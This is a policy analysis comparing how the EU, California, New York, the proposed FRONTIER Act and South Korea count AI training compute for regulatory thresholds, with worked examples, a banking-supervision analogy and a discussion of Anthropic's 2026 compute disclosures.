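The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly contain any information from them. Erben and colleagues liken them to earlier research, which also benefits every later model. A developer might not have found a good training method without its failed experiments, but it would be unclear which model's total should include them, since the same lesson may improve every model the company trains afterwards.

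Small experiments had a negligible effect on Llama's compute count. To predict the performance of the full model, Meta used trial models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP each, less than 0.03 per cent of the main run. Meta also made a "code expert" by taking a copy of the model from the main run and training it on another trillion tokens, mostly computer code. If the copy had all 405 billion parameters, this took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the main run. Meta used the code expert to collect human feedback and to generate training data for Llama. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to train the code expert would probably be excluded because it is an auxiliary model, but the compute used to generate the data would count.

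Recomputation can have a larger effect. The software normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass, but to save memory it can discard them and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, which raises the total by a third. Both rules exclude recomputation because it doesn't change the finished model. The architecture formula omits it automatically, but a developer using the hardware method has to make sure that its utilisation figure covers only the operations the model required, not everything the chips executed. Meta avoided the issue for most of Llama's training because it managed memory well enough to train on texts of 8,192 tokens without recomputation.

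Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second each time the precision of the numbers is halved, for example when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Counting operations equally at every precision makes sense as long as they contribute about equally to what the model learns. Erben and colleagues report that, at the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit.

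This argument is weaker for extreme cases. The experimental BitNet design stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. For such models, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six might fall to 0.16. A model with Llama's size and training data would then count as 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, instead of nearly four times the threshold. But they derive the 0.16 from the operations' energy use, which is about 38 times lower, not from their number. A regulator that counted each simple addition as one operation would get a far higher total. Integer arithmetic raises a related problem in the EU, whose threshold is in floating-point operations. The Commission tells providers to ignore differences in floating-point precision but does not mention integer operations, which California's law expressly covers.

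Generating synthetic data takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model generates its own training data and then trains once on all of it, generation adds a third to the compute used to train on that data. Generation can add much more if some of the data is discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. When fine-tuning Llama, Meta typically had the model write 10 to 30 answers to a question and kept the best one. Writing that many answers takes roughly 3 to 10 times as many operations as training once on the best one. This could still have added at most about a tenth to Llama's total, because fine-tuning was a small part of the run.

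Erben and colleagues advised against counting synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledged that the Act's recital suggests counting them. They argued that such data are much like text written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced them. They also warned against treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys them. The Commission compromised by excluding synthetic data that are publicly accessible. A provider can therefore reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then train on them too. A company that buys private synthetic data has to count operations that someone else performed and may not have recorded.

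Reinforcement learning produces data in a similar way, through the model's attempts at tasks. The most extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A count that left out the attempts would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the attempts because they depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training a different model.

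Language models do not usually search through that many possibilities for each token. If a model trains once on each of its attempts, generating them adds about a third to the compute for that stage, as with other synthetic data, and more if many attempts go unused. The effect on total compute depends on the size of the stage. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 per cent of all compute. Some other post-training methods use very little. One method that taught Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama, to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 0.001 per cent of the model's original training compute. It still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

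Combined models are the other case in which a counting rule can change the total tenfold. Developers sometimes average the parameters of several versions of a model. Suppose two versions share a base that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each version then took another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Averaging copies saved at different points in a single run adds almost no compute.

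Compute is harder to count for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The sum is 10^26, but Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25, because such a combination mainly reuses abilities its parts already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the parameters that go into a combined model, and the Frontier Model Forum does the same if the developer trains the parts together afterwards. Counting all the parts is safer for a threshold, although it will overstate the abilities of some combined models.

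### How much error the rules allow

The Commission lets providers use any method of estimation, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They also have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for the fact that many providers will make the estimate before training is complete. However, it means that if a provider reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

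The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about simplifications. It accepts them if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent, and lists several minor parts of a model that a developer may ignore as examples. By that standard, the simple architecture formula was not quite accurate enough for Llama, since the detailed count was about 7 per cent higher. Erben and colleagues would instead let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the compute, unless the regulator asks about a particular one. They chose 20 per cent because the uncertainty in the estimates is about that large.

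Erben and colleagues compared 23 models for which Epoch AI had estimates by both methods. The two totals differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, but the gap varied widely between models. To reduce the effect of these differences, they would require developers to report both totals and would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. For Llama, this gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could also treat a large gap between the totals as a sign of a possible mistake or omission.

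The Commission did not adopt this proposal, so a provider can choose the method that gives the lower figure. If a model's total were 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the hardware method, and the gap between methods were the same as for Llama, the architecture formula would give about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two figures are within 30 per cent of each other, but only the higher one is above the EU threshold.

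## Whether the same figure means the same thing in two countries

The European Commission takes several pages to explain which operations a developer should count, while American legislators do it in one sentence. Two developers could each follow their own country's text and measure perfectly, yet reach different totals for identical training runs.

The EU and New York also use the number differently. An EU provider that reaches the threshold must send the Commission its estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and explain how it made the estimate. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lists what a developer must publish about a new frontier model, such as its release date and the languages it supports. Training compute is not on the list, so a New York developer needs the number only to work out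 whether the law covers it.

### What each text counts

The European Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on the interpretation in its guidelines, but the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data as training compute, but not the compute used to train teacher and reward models.

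California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* shows the same sentence in the New York code that takes effect in January. The shared definition does not specify what makes a modification material or how to estimate the total, and it does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed runs.

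The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, refers to "technical specifications" in "subsection (l)" of its definitions, but the definitions have numbered paragraphs, not lettered subsections. The reference is almost certainly to paragraph 12 rather than to an annex like the European one, because l is the twelfth letter and the bill's other cross-references follow the same pattern. Paragraph 12 contains only the figure of 10^26 and a sentence much like California's.

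The bill counts any other "substantial modification", where California counts material ones. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as releasing the model's parameters or adding a feature. This definition is useful for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but it fits badly in a rule for counting compute, because releasing parameters takes no training compute and a term that applies only to frontier models is little help in deciding whether a model is one. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set criteria for substantial modifications, but the bill's rulemaking section gives the Under Secretary no express power to decide which operations count.

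South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has drafted a notice with a rule for counting training compute. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, responded to the draft in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). According to BSA, the total would include all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but developers could leave out computation that did not contribute materially to an actual improvement in performance. BSA objected in August that the draft does not define a material contribution. It also asked the ministry to wait for a working group on the Act, which BSA expects to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

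| Item | EU guidelines | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | South Korea (draft notice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Floating-point |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule | Included | Included | Included if "related to training" |
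| Private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included if "related to training" |
| Data preprocessing | Not named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Training of a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Developer may exclude them if they did not improve performance |
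| Earlier training by another company | Included | Apparently included | Apparently included | Apparently included |

A gap in the American columns does not mean that the item is excluded. American courts usually read "include" as introducing examples, not a complete list. A regulator could therefore argue that synthetic data count even though the legislature did not name them, and a developer could argue the opposite with about equal confidence.

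Differences in which operations a threshold counts are easy to overlook. In a memo comparing California's law with the EU AI Act, the law firm Freshfields gives both thresholds in "integer or floating-point operations", although the EU's covers only floating-point ones. This error matters little while developers train mainly in floating-point formats.

The texts also differ on what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pretraining run as further development of the same model, even after release. Suppose a provider pretrains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes a coding model and a chat model from it, using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for each. Counted separately, each product took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. On a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines, they are a single model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.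 The American definitions follow a chain from an earlier model to a later one, which suggests a separate total for each product.

This broad idea of a model has led to conflicting readings of what the guidelines say about distillation. Under one paragraph, a provider need not count the compute used to train the parent model. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that this compute does count and that a smaller variant therefore keeps the larger model's legal status. The passage on a model's lifecycle gives this view some support because it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. The explicit exclusion seems the better guide to which compute counts. Still, a provider that distils its own large model into a small one has reason to ask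 the Commission before assuming that the small one is exempt.

### A training run on both sides of the American threshold

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data for the same model. The total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP without the synthetic data and 1.1 × 10^26 with it.

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Result |
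|---|---|---|
| EU, data kept private | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| EU, data published | 9 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| California, New York or FRONTIER Act, without synthetic data | 9 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| California, New York or FRONTIER Act, with synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| South Korea, all synthetic data counted | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| South Korea, only the used quarter of the data counted | 9.5 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |

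In the EU, the developer has the same duties whether or not it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, because pretraining alone is seven times the threshold. In the United States, the law applies only if that compute counts. A developer that wants to stay outside the law can argue that generating text is not training because it adjusts no parameters. A regulator can reply that the definition covers computing "for" the training run, and that the developer generated the data only for that purpose. The regulator's reading fits the aim of the law better, since the data improve the model, but a developer that chose the lower figure would not obviously be acting in bad faith.

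The last row of the table assumes that the developer discarded three quarters of the text it generated. Under the Korean draft, a developer might argue that the discarded text did not improve the model, and so subtract 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model above the threshold would still have to meet the Korean Act's other two conditions, on advanced techniques and serious risk.

In reinforcement learning, as with synthetic data, a model writes much of the text it trains on. The American definitions name reinforcement learning, so the operations for writing that text presumably count. If the developer instead has the model write solutions in advance, uses a program to select the correct ones and then fine-tunes the model on them, the chips do much the same work, but the developer can call the writing synthetic data and leave it out. Some training methods fit either description, so a developer near 10^26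 operations could lower its total by relabeling a stage.

The two totals in this example differ by 22 per cent, which is less than the 30 per cent error the Commission accepts in an estimate. The American definitions give no margin of error. The choice of definition still matters under the Commission's margin, because honest measurement errors fall on both sides of the true figure, while developers that want to avoid a threshold will all choose the reading that lowers their total.

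### Fine-tuning another company's model

The second case concerns who is responsible. A company fine-tunes another developer's model for its own product. Training the original model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the fine-tuning took 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

In the EU, the original model is already above the threshold, so its developer has the systemic-risk duties. The fine-tuner becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25, and this company used half that, so it would normally have no provider duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

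The Commission chose a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on the same documents takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would have covered small adjustments to large models and missed extensive changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, but expects the number to grow.

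The result changes if the fine-tuning company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. Under the guidelines, the legal threshold then replaces the original figure. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and this company used 4.5 times that amount. It would therefore become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, although its documentation would need to cover only the modification. Because its legal position depends on whether someone else disclosed the original figure, the company has an incentive to find an estimate. Any credible figure above 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP would free it from these obligations.

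Many companies fine-tune a model through its developer's online service and never hold a copy of it. The Commission suggests that control of the parameters may decide whether the customer or the original provider made the modification. If the provider made it, the one-third test does not apply.

California's law appears to count the original training run toward the fine-tuned model's total, which would make it a frontier model. It is less clear that anyone is its frontier developer, defined as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. The fine-tuner used only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the original developer used 9 × 10^25, both below the threshold. Read literally, the law could class the model as a frontier model without requiring either company to publish a report.

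A court might avoid this result by attributing the whole 1.05 × 10^26 to the fine-tuner, since the specification includes the original run and expressly covers changes to a "preceding foundation model". That reading would make the fine-tuner responsible and leave the original developer with no duties for its own model. The FRONTIER Act supports this reading more easily because its definition of a frontier developer refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, without the words about what that person used.

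South Korea's draft is clearer about who would be responsible. An operator whose substantial modification brings an AI within the law's scope would take on all the duties, including those for earlier stages of development. BSA argues that this puts the burden on the party that knows least, because a fine-tuner may have no access to the original training data or test results. It asks the ministry to limit the fine-tuner's duties to risks from its own changes, which resembles the EU's approach to documentation. BSA's objection is fair, but if the original developer also has no duties, someone still has to examine the abilities the model already had.

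A cumulative total makes responsibility depend heavily on how close the original model came to the threshold. If it took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another 1.1 × 10^24 of fine-tuning, or about 1 per cent, brings the total to just over 10^26. The EU's one-third test prevents such a small change from making a company a provider, but it leaves a gap. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. The addition is only 31 per cent of the original, so the second company would not normally be a provider, and the original developer's model was below the threshold before the modification.

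Repeated changes widen this gap. The guidelines do not explain how to treat a series of modifications by different companies. Three companies in turn could each add 30 per cent to the training compute of the model they received, and together more than double it, without any of them reaching the one-third threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat one of them as a provider, but it would have to show that the company had significantly changed the model.

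### What bank supervisors learned from a shared ratio

Banking shows how far a shared measure can diverge even when countries start from the same rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank regulators, agrees minimum standards that its members write into national law. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which it calculates by multiplying each asset by a percentage, called a risk weight, that reflects the asset's risk. Supervisors let many large banks use their own models to estimate that risk. A bank with €5 million of capital and €100 million of loans reports a capital ratio of 12.5 per cent if its model gives the loans a risk weight of 40 per cent, but 8.3 per cent if the weight is 60 per cent.

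Banks own different assets, so comparing their published ratios could not show how much of the difference came from their models. In exercises published in 2013, the Basel Committee therefore had banks assess the same hypothetical portfolios. For credit risk, 32 large banking groups assessed a common set of governments, banks and companies, most of them unlikely to default. The groups largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how much risk each one posed.

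To estimate how this disagreement affected reported ratios, the Committee started from a capital ratio of 10 per cent and adjusted each bank's risk weights to the group median. The ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10 per cent for 22 of the 32 banks, but moved by as much as two points in either direction for the outliers. An outlier's reported 10 per cent could therefore correspond to about 8 or 12 per cent by the standards of a typical bank in the exercise. In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in the banks' assets, and much of the rest to differences in practice among banks and supervisors.

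The spread was wider for trading portfolios. The Committee gave 15 banks identical positions, and for the most diversified portfolio the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest. Some of the gap arose because supervisors applied different multipliers to the models' results or restricted which models a bank could use. A second round, published in December 2013, added more complex positions, which generally produced more variation.

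Supervisors now use cruder measures alongside the capital ratio. One is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its total exposure, without risk weights, and has a minimum of 3 per cent. The Committee had agreed on it in 2010, before these exercises, but the results strengthened the case for a measure that did not depend on banks' models. Even this simple ratio needed a common definition of exposure, because American and international accounting standards treat derivatives differently, and the same bank could look much larger under one than under the other. The Committee published that definition in January 2014.

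The output floor, agreed in December 2017, limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models of its own, though different models can still give different results. Once fully phased in, it requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the Committee's standard formulas. If those formulas give €100 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion, even if its own estimate is lower. The EU's phase-in began in January 2025.

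### A similar test for training compute

A compute exercise could use hypothetical training runs in place of portfolios. Its organisers would describe perhaps a dozen runs, including those for a mixture-of-experts model, a model distilled from a larger one, a model with a long reinforcement learning stage and a product fine-tuned from another company's model. Developers and regulators in each country would calculate the total compute for each run and decide who was responsible under each law. Nobody would have to train a model, and participants would not have to disclose anything about their own.

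The exercise would need two rounds to separate legal disagreement from measurement error. In the first, every participant would receive the exact number of operations in each activity, so any differences between their counts would come from how they read the rules. In the second, they would receive only realistic records, such as chip-hours, token counts and an incomplete log of interruptions. When Erben and colleagues compared the two counting methods, they used existing estimates and did not ask different developers to count the same run. This exercise would show whether developers make similar choices when the records are ambiguous.

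The Basel Committee expressed its results as changes in a capital ratio because supervisors acted on that ratio. For compute, the equivalent would be the number of participants who place the same run on each side of a threshold. Under American law, a 20 per cent spread would not affect the classification of a run at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could for one at 9 × 10^25.

Regulators could also borrow the two crude measures. A counterpart to the leverage ratio would apply the hardware method to every chip-hour a developer used on a model, including those spent on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and would assume the same utilisation for everyone. With an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the result would be close to the detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, but it would match the detailed count much less closely for a developer that used its chips inefficiently or spent many of the hours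 on experiments.

A compute version of the output floor would let a developer make its own detailed count but not report less than a fixed share of the crude one. Suppose the developer in the first case reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while its chip-hours give a crude total of 1.4 × 10^26. A floor of 72.5 per cent would raise the reported figure to just over 1.01 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The percentage for computing would need its own evidence, because bank regulators chose 72.5 per cent as a compromise among themselves.

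Compute should be easier to compare than bank risk in one respect, because the number of operations in a finished training run is a fact about the past, while a risk weight depends on a forecast. Nobody can observe the true probability of default for a borrower that has never defaulted. Once regulators agree on which operations to count, a correct answer exists, and most of the remaining differences come from missing records or mistakes. But hypothetical training runs used for comparison would go out of date faster than hypothetical loans. A set written in 2023 would have had little reason to include long reinforcement learning stages.

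A capital ratio is also more directly connected to safety than a compute total. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank that raises its ratio is better protected if its loans go bad. A low compute total does not by itself protect anyone, and even if countries agreed perfectly on the count, it would still be unclear how much danger a given number of operations represents.

The larger difference is that the Basel Committee tested how banks applied standards its members had already agreed on, and it had a programme for reviewing how each country put them into law. Governments have no common text on training compute, so the first round of any exercise would mostly measure differences between statutes. Some of these would be easy to fix. California, New York and Congress could adopt the Commission's treatment of synthetic data by adding one sentence, without changing their 10^26 thresholds. Agreement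 on fine-tuning would be harder, because the EU counts only the compute the second company added, while the American texts count the total.

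## What developers disclose and how accurate outside estimates are

Few people outside the companies can see training compute totals, and a shared counting rule is useful only to those who can. EU regulators have access to the figures but must protect trade secrets. California and New York use a compute threshold but don't require developers to report the number to anyone. The public relies on voluntary statements and outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic wrote that public estimates for its own models had typically been too high.

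### What developers have to report

EU providers send the Commission an estimate of training compute when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act also requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to record in their technical documentation the computing resources they used for training. They keep this documentation themselves and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) or a national authority on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

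The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary text from July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance, includes a standard documentation form. The information for the AI Office includes training compute to two significant figures, the counting method, and the days of work by each type of chip. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and one at 3 × 10^25 may look identical to them. Companies that build products on the model get no compute figure.

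The AI Office can use the chip-days to make its own rough hardware count, though providers report them on the form to only one significant figure. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 1.285 million chip-days, which a provider would enter as 1 million. That rounding alone would lower the hardware count by 22 per cent.

The EU AI Act makes little information about training compute public. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission's template asks for the amount of text in broad bands, and the top band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Inclusion would suggest that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP, but not how much more, and the Commission can also designate models that used less.

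The EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, provided the two sides have an agreement that protects it. Governments that wanted to compare training compute totals would therefore need confidentiality agreements as well as a common rule for counting compute.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report on each new frontier model that covers details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Neither California's list nor New York's includes training compute. A transparency report is also weak evidence that a model is above the threshold, because a company may voluntarily publish the same information about a smaller model.

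According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law does not require companies to make any claim about training compute that officials could verify. California may change this, since it announced further steps toward mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

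The FRONTIER Act would give a very large developer's licensed evaluator access to unredacted records. These presumably include records of training runs, so at least one outsider would be closer to knowing how much compute the developer used.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Meta's disclosures about Llama 3.1 are unusually detailed, enough for anyone to calculate its compute by two methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual survey led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in 2025. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

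The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers had revised their indicators since 2024 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM's result is better evidence that disclosure is possible, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and so has less to lose by disclosing.

Companies usually keep compute totals secret for competitive reasons. A rival that knows both a model's total and its performance can work out how efficient the training was, and so whether the developer has found a better method. Outsiders with access to a company face similar limits on what they can publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most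 informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

Some companies publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. How a company divides its compute between activities does not show how much it used to train any one model.

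### How outsiders estimate the total

When a developer publishes enough about a model's design, Epoch AI estimates training compute with the architecture formula. For other models, it uses whatever evidence is available, such as reports about the hardware, statements about cost, or the model's test scores.

The usual estimate for GPT-4 comes from hardware. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent. Using the middle of each range, the hardware method gives

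25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10^12) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25, but this apparent precision depends on the report being correct.

Estimates from cost are usually less precise. Suppose a chief executive says that a training run cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost was $20 million, with H100 chips at $3 an hour and 30 per cent utilisation, the run used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it was $50 million, with chips at $2 an hour and 50 per cent utilisation, the run used about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of six and fall on either side of the EU threshold.

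For some models, Epoch AI has little evidence of training compute except benchmark scores. It compares them with the scores of models whose compute is better known and infers how much compute would produce a similar result. The method works if the developer trains about as efficiently as the developers of the comparison models. If the developer needs only a third as much compute to reach a given score, the estimate will be three times the true figure.

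Spending figures can also lead outsiders to overestimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development. Only a minority of that research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. An estimate based on the size of OpenAI's data centres would therefore have been too high if it assumed that most of the chips were training the next release.

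Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are. Each label has a 90 per cent range, which should contain the true figure nine times in ten. The table applies these ranges to the American threshold.

| Label | Stated range | Lowest estimate whose whole range is at or above 10^26 FLOP | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 is really below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 15% |
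| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^27 | 31% |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 30 | 3 × 10^27 | 37% |

The percentages in the last column assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The second assumption matters more. If estimates for a particular developer are typically double the true value, a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 FLOP has an even chance of being below the threshold, whatever its label.

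These ranges are acceptable for Epoch AI's main purpose of tracking trends across many models and many powers of ten. They are much too wide for determining whether a law applies to a particular model, unless the estimate is far from the threshold.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Outside estimators seldom learn how accurate their estimates were. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress.

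Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made similar points in a post the same day and then clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. Without that clarification, the figure could have covered only pretraining, and a long reinforcement learning stage might have taken many of the same models above 10^26.

A comment under backslashN's post shows how an estimate of this kind can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the compute behind large models, had put the initial training of one group of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 operations. This implied about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. In the architecture formula, the two versions are

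6 × (650 × 10^9) × (650 × 10^9 × 120) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (450 × 10^9 × 60) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total fell by a factor of four, although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. The number of parameters has such a large effect because it is used twice in the calculation, once directly and once to set the amount of text. Nesov had no direct evidence for the number of parameters and had estimated it partly from the profit margin that Anthropic might make when customers use the model. The lower figure is compatible with Anthropic's statement because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it, so the figure does not independently confirm the statement.

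Kaplan's remark that public estimates were typically too high is more serious than a wide range of error would be, because random errors partly cancel when a researcher averages over many models, while errors in the same direction do not. However, Kaplan did not say how large the error was, and his remark concerns only one company. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, estimates for other developers may be more accurate. McCandlish also acknowledged that he cannot see competitors' training data, so even the companies are partly guessing about one another.

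机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and that Anthropic needs large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The low totals do not mean that Anthropic is short of chips, and an outsider who counted its chips correctly could still be badly wrong about how much compute went into one model.

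### The figure of 10^27

Four days before Kaplan's article, Sacks put the training compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes reports the figure but gives no source or counting method.

Both statements could be true, since Kaplan was talking about most of the models that one company released in a year, and some of those were presumably small. The statements are harder to reconcile for the models that Kaplan says advanced the frontier, because at least some of those used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure.

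The figure of 10^27 FLOP may describe the next generation of models better than the current one. Nesov now expects the large pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from his earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. This forecast relies on the same chain of assumptions that had just been off by a factor of four. Basing a legal threshold on it or on Sacks's number would be unwise without knowing how each was derived.

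### What outsiders still cannot check

Anthropic did not give a total for each model, say which models are above 10^26, or publish its counting method. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, for example, whether the totals include the operations used to generate synthetic data or to train an earlier model from which a newer one was developed. These choices could matter for any model that Anthropic places just below the American threshold.

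There are reasons to believe the statement anyway. Anthropic used its low totals to argue for a threshold that would cover more of its own models, which a company underreporting to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that he accepted a competitive disadvantage in releasing the information. However, Anthropic sells AI models and benefits from a reputation for efficient training, which gives it a reason to report low totals.

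The European Commission may already know more, because it should have received a notification for any Claude model above 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic released in the EU in 2026.

### Which Claude models the American thresholds reach

If Anthropic counted roughly as California does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Customers cannot tell from a model's capabilities whether it is covered, since some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier when they came out.

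Anthropic appears to be covered. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework under SB 53, which suggests that it had trained a model above the threshold, had started to, or did not want to risk assuming that it hadn't. The law does not require transparency reports on its models below the threshold, so although Anthropic publishes safety reports on them, the state cannot fine it for stopping. California's definition of a critical safety incident also refers mainly to frontier models.

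According to IT之家, McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as one that escaped regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone. A regulator would have had difficulty finding this gap from public information, because the available estimates put some of the models involved on the wrong side of the threshold. If Nesov's original figure of 3 × 10^26 had been correct, the models it described would have used three times the threshold amount of compute, and there would have been no obvious reason to lower the threshold to cover them.

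## How a reported figure could be verified

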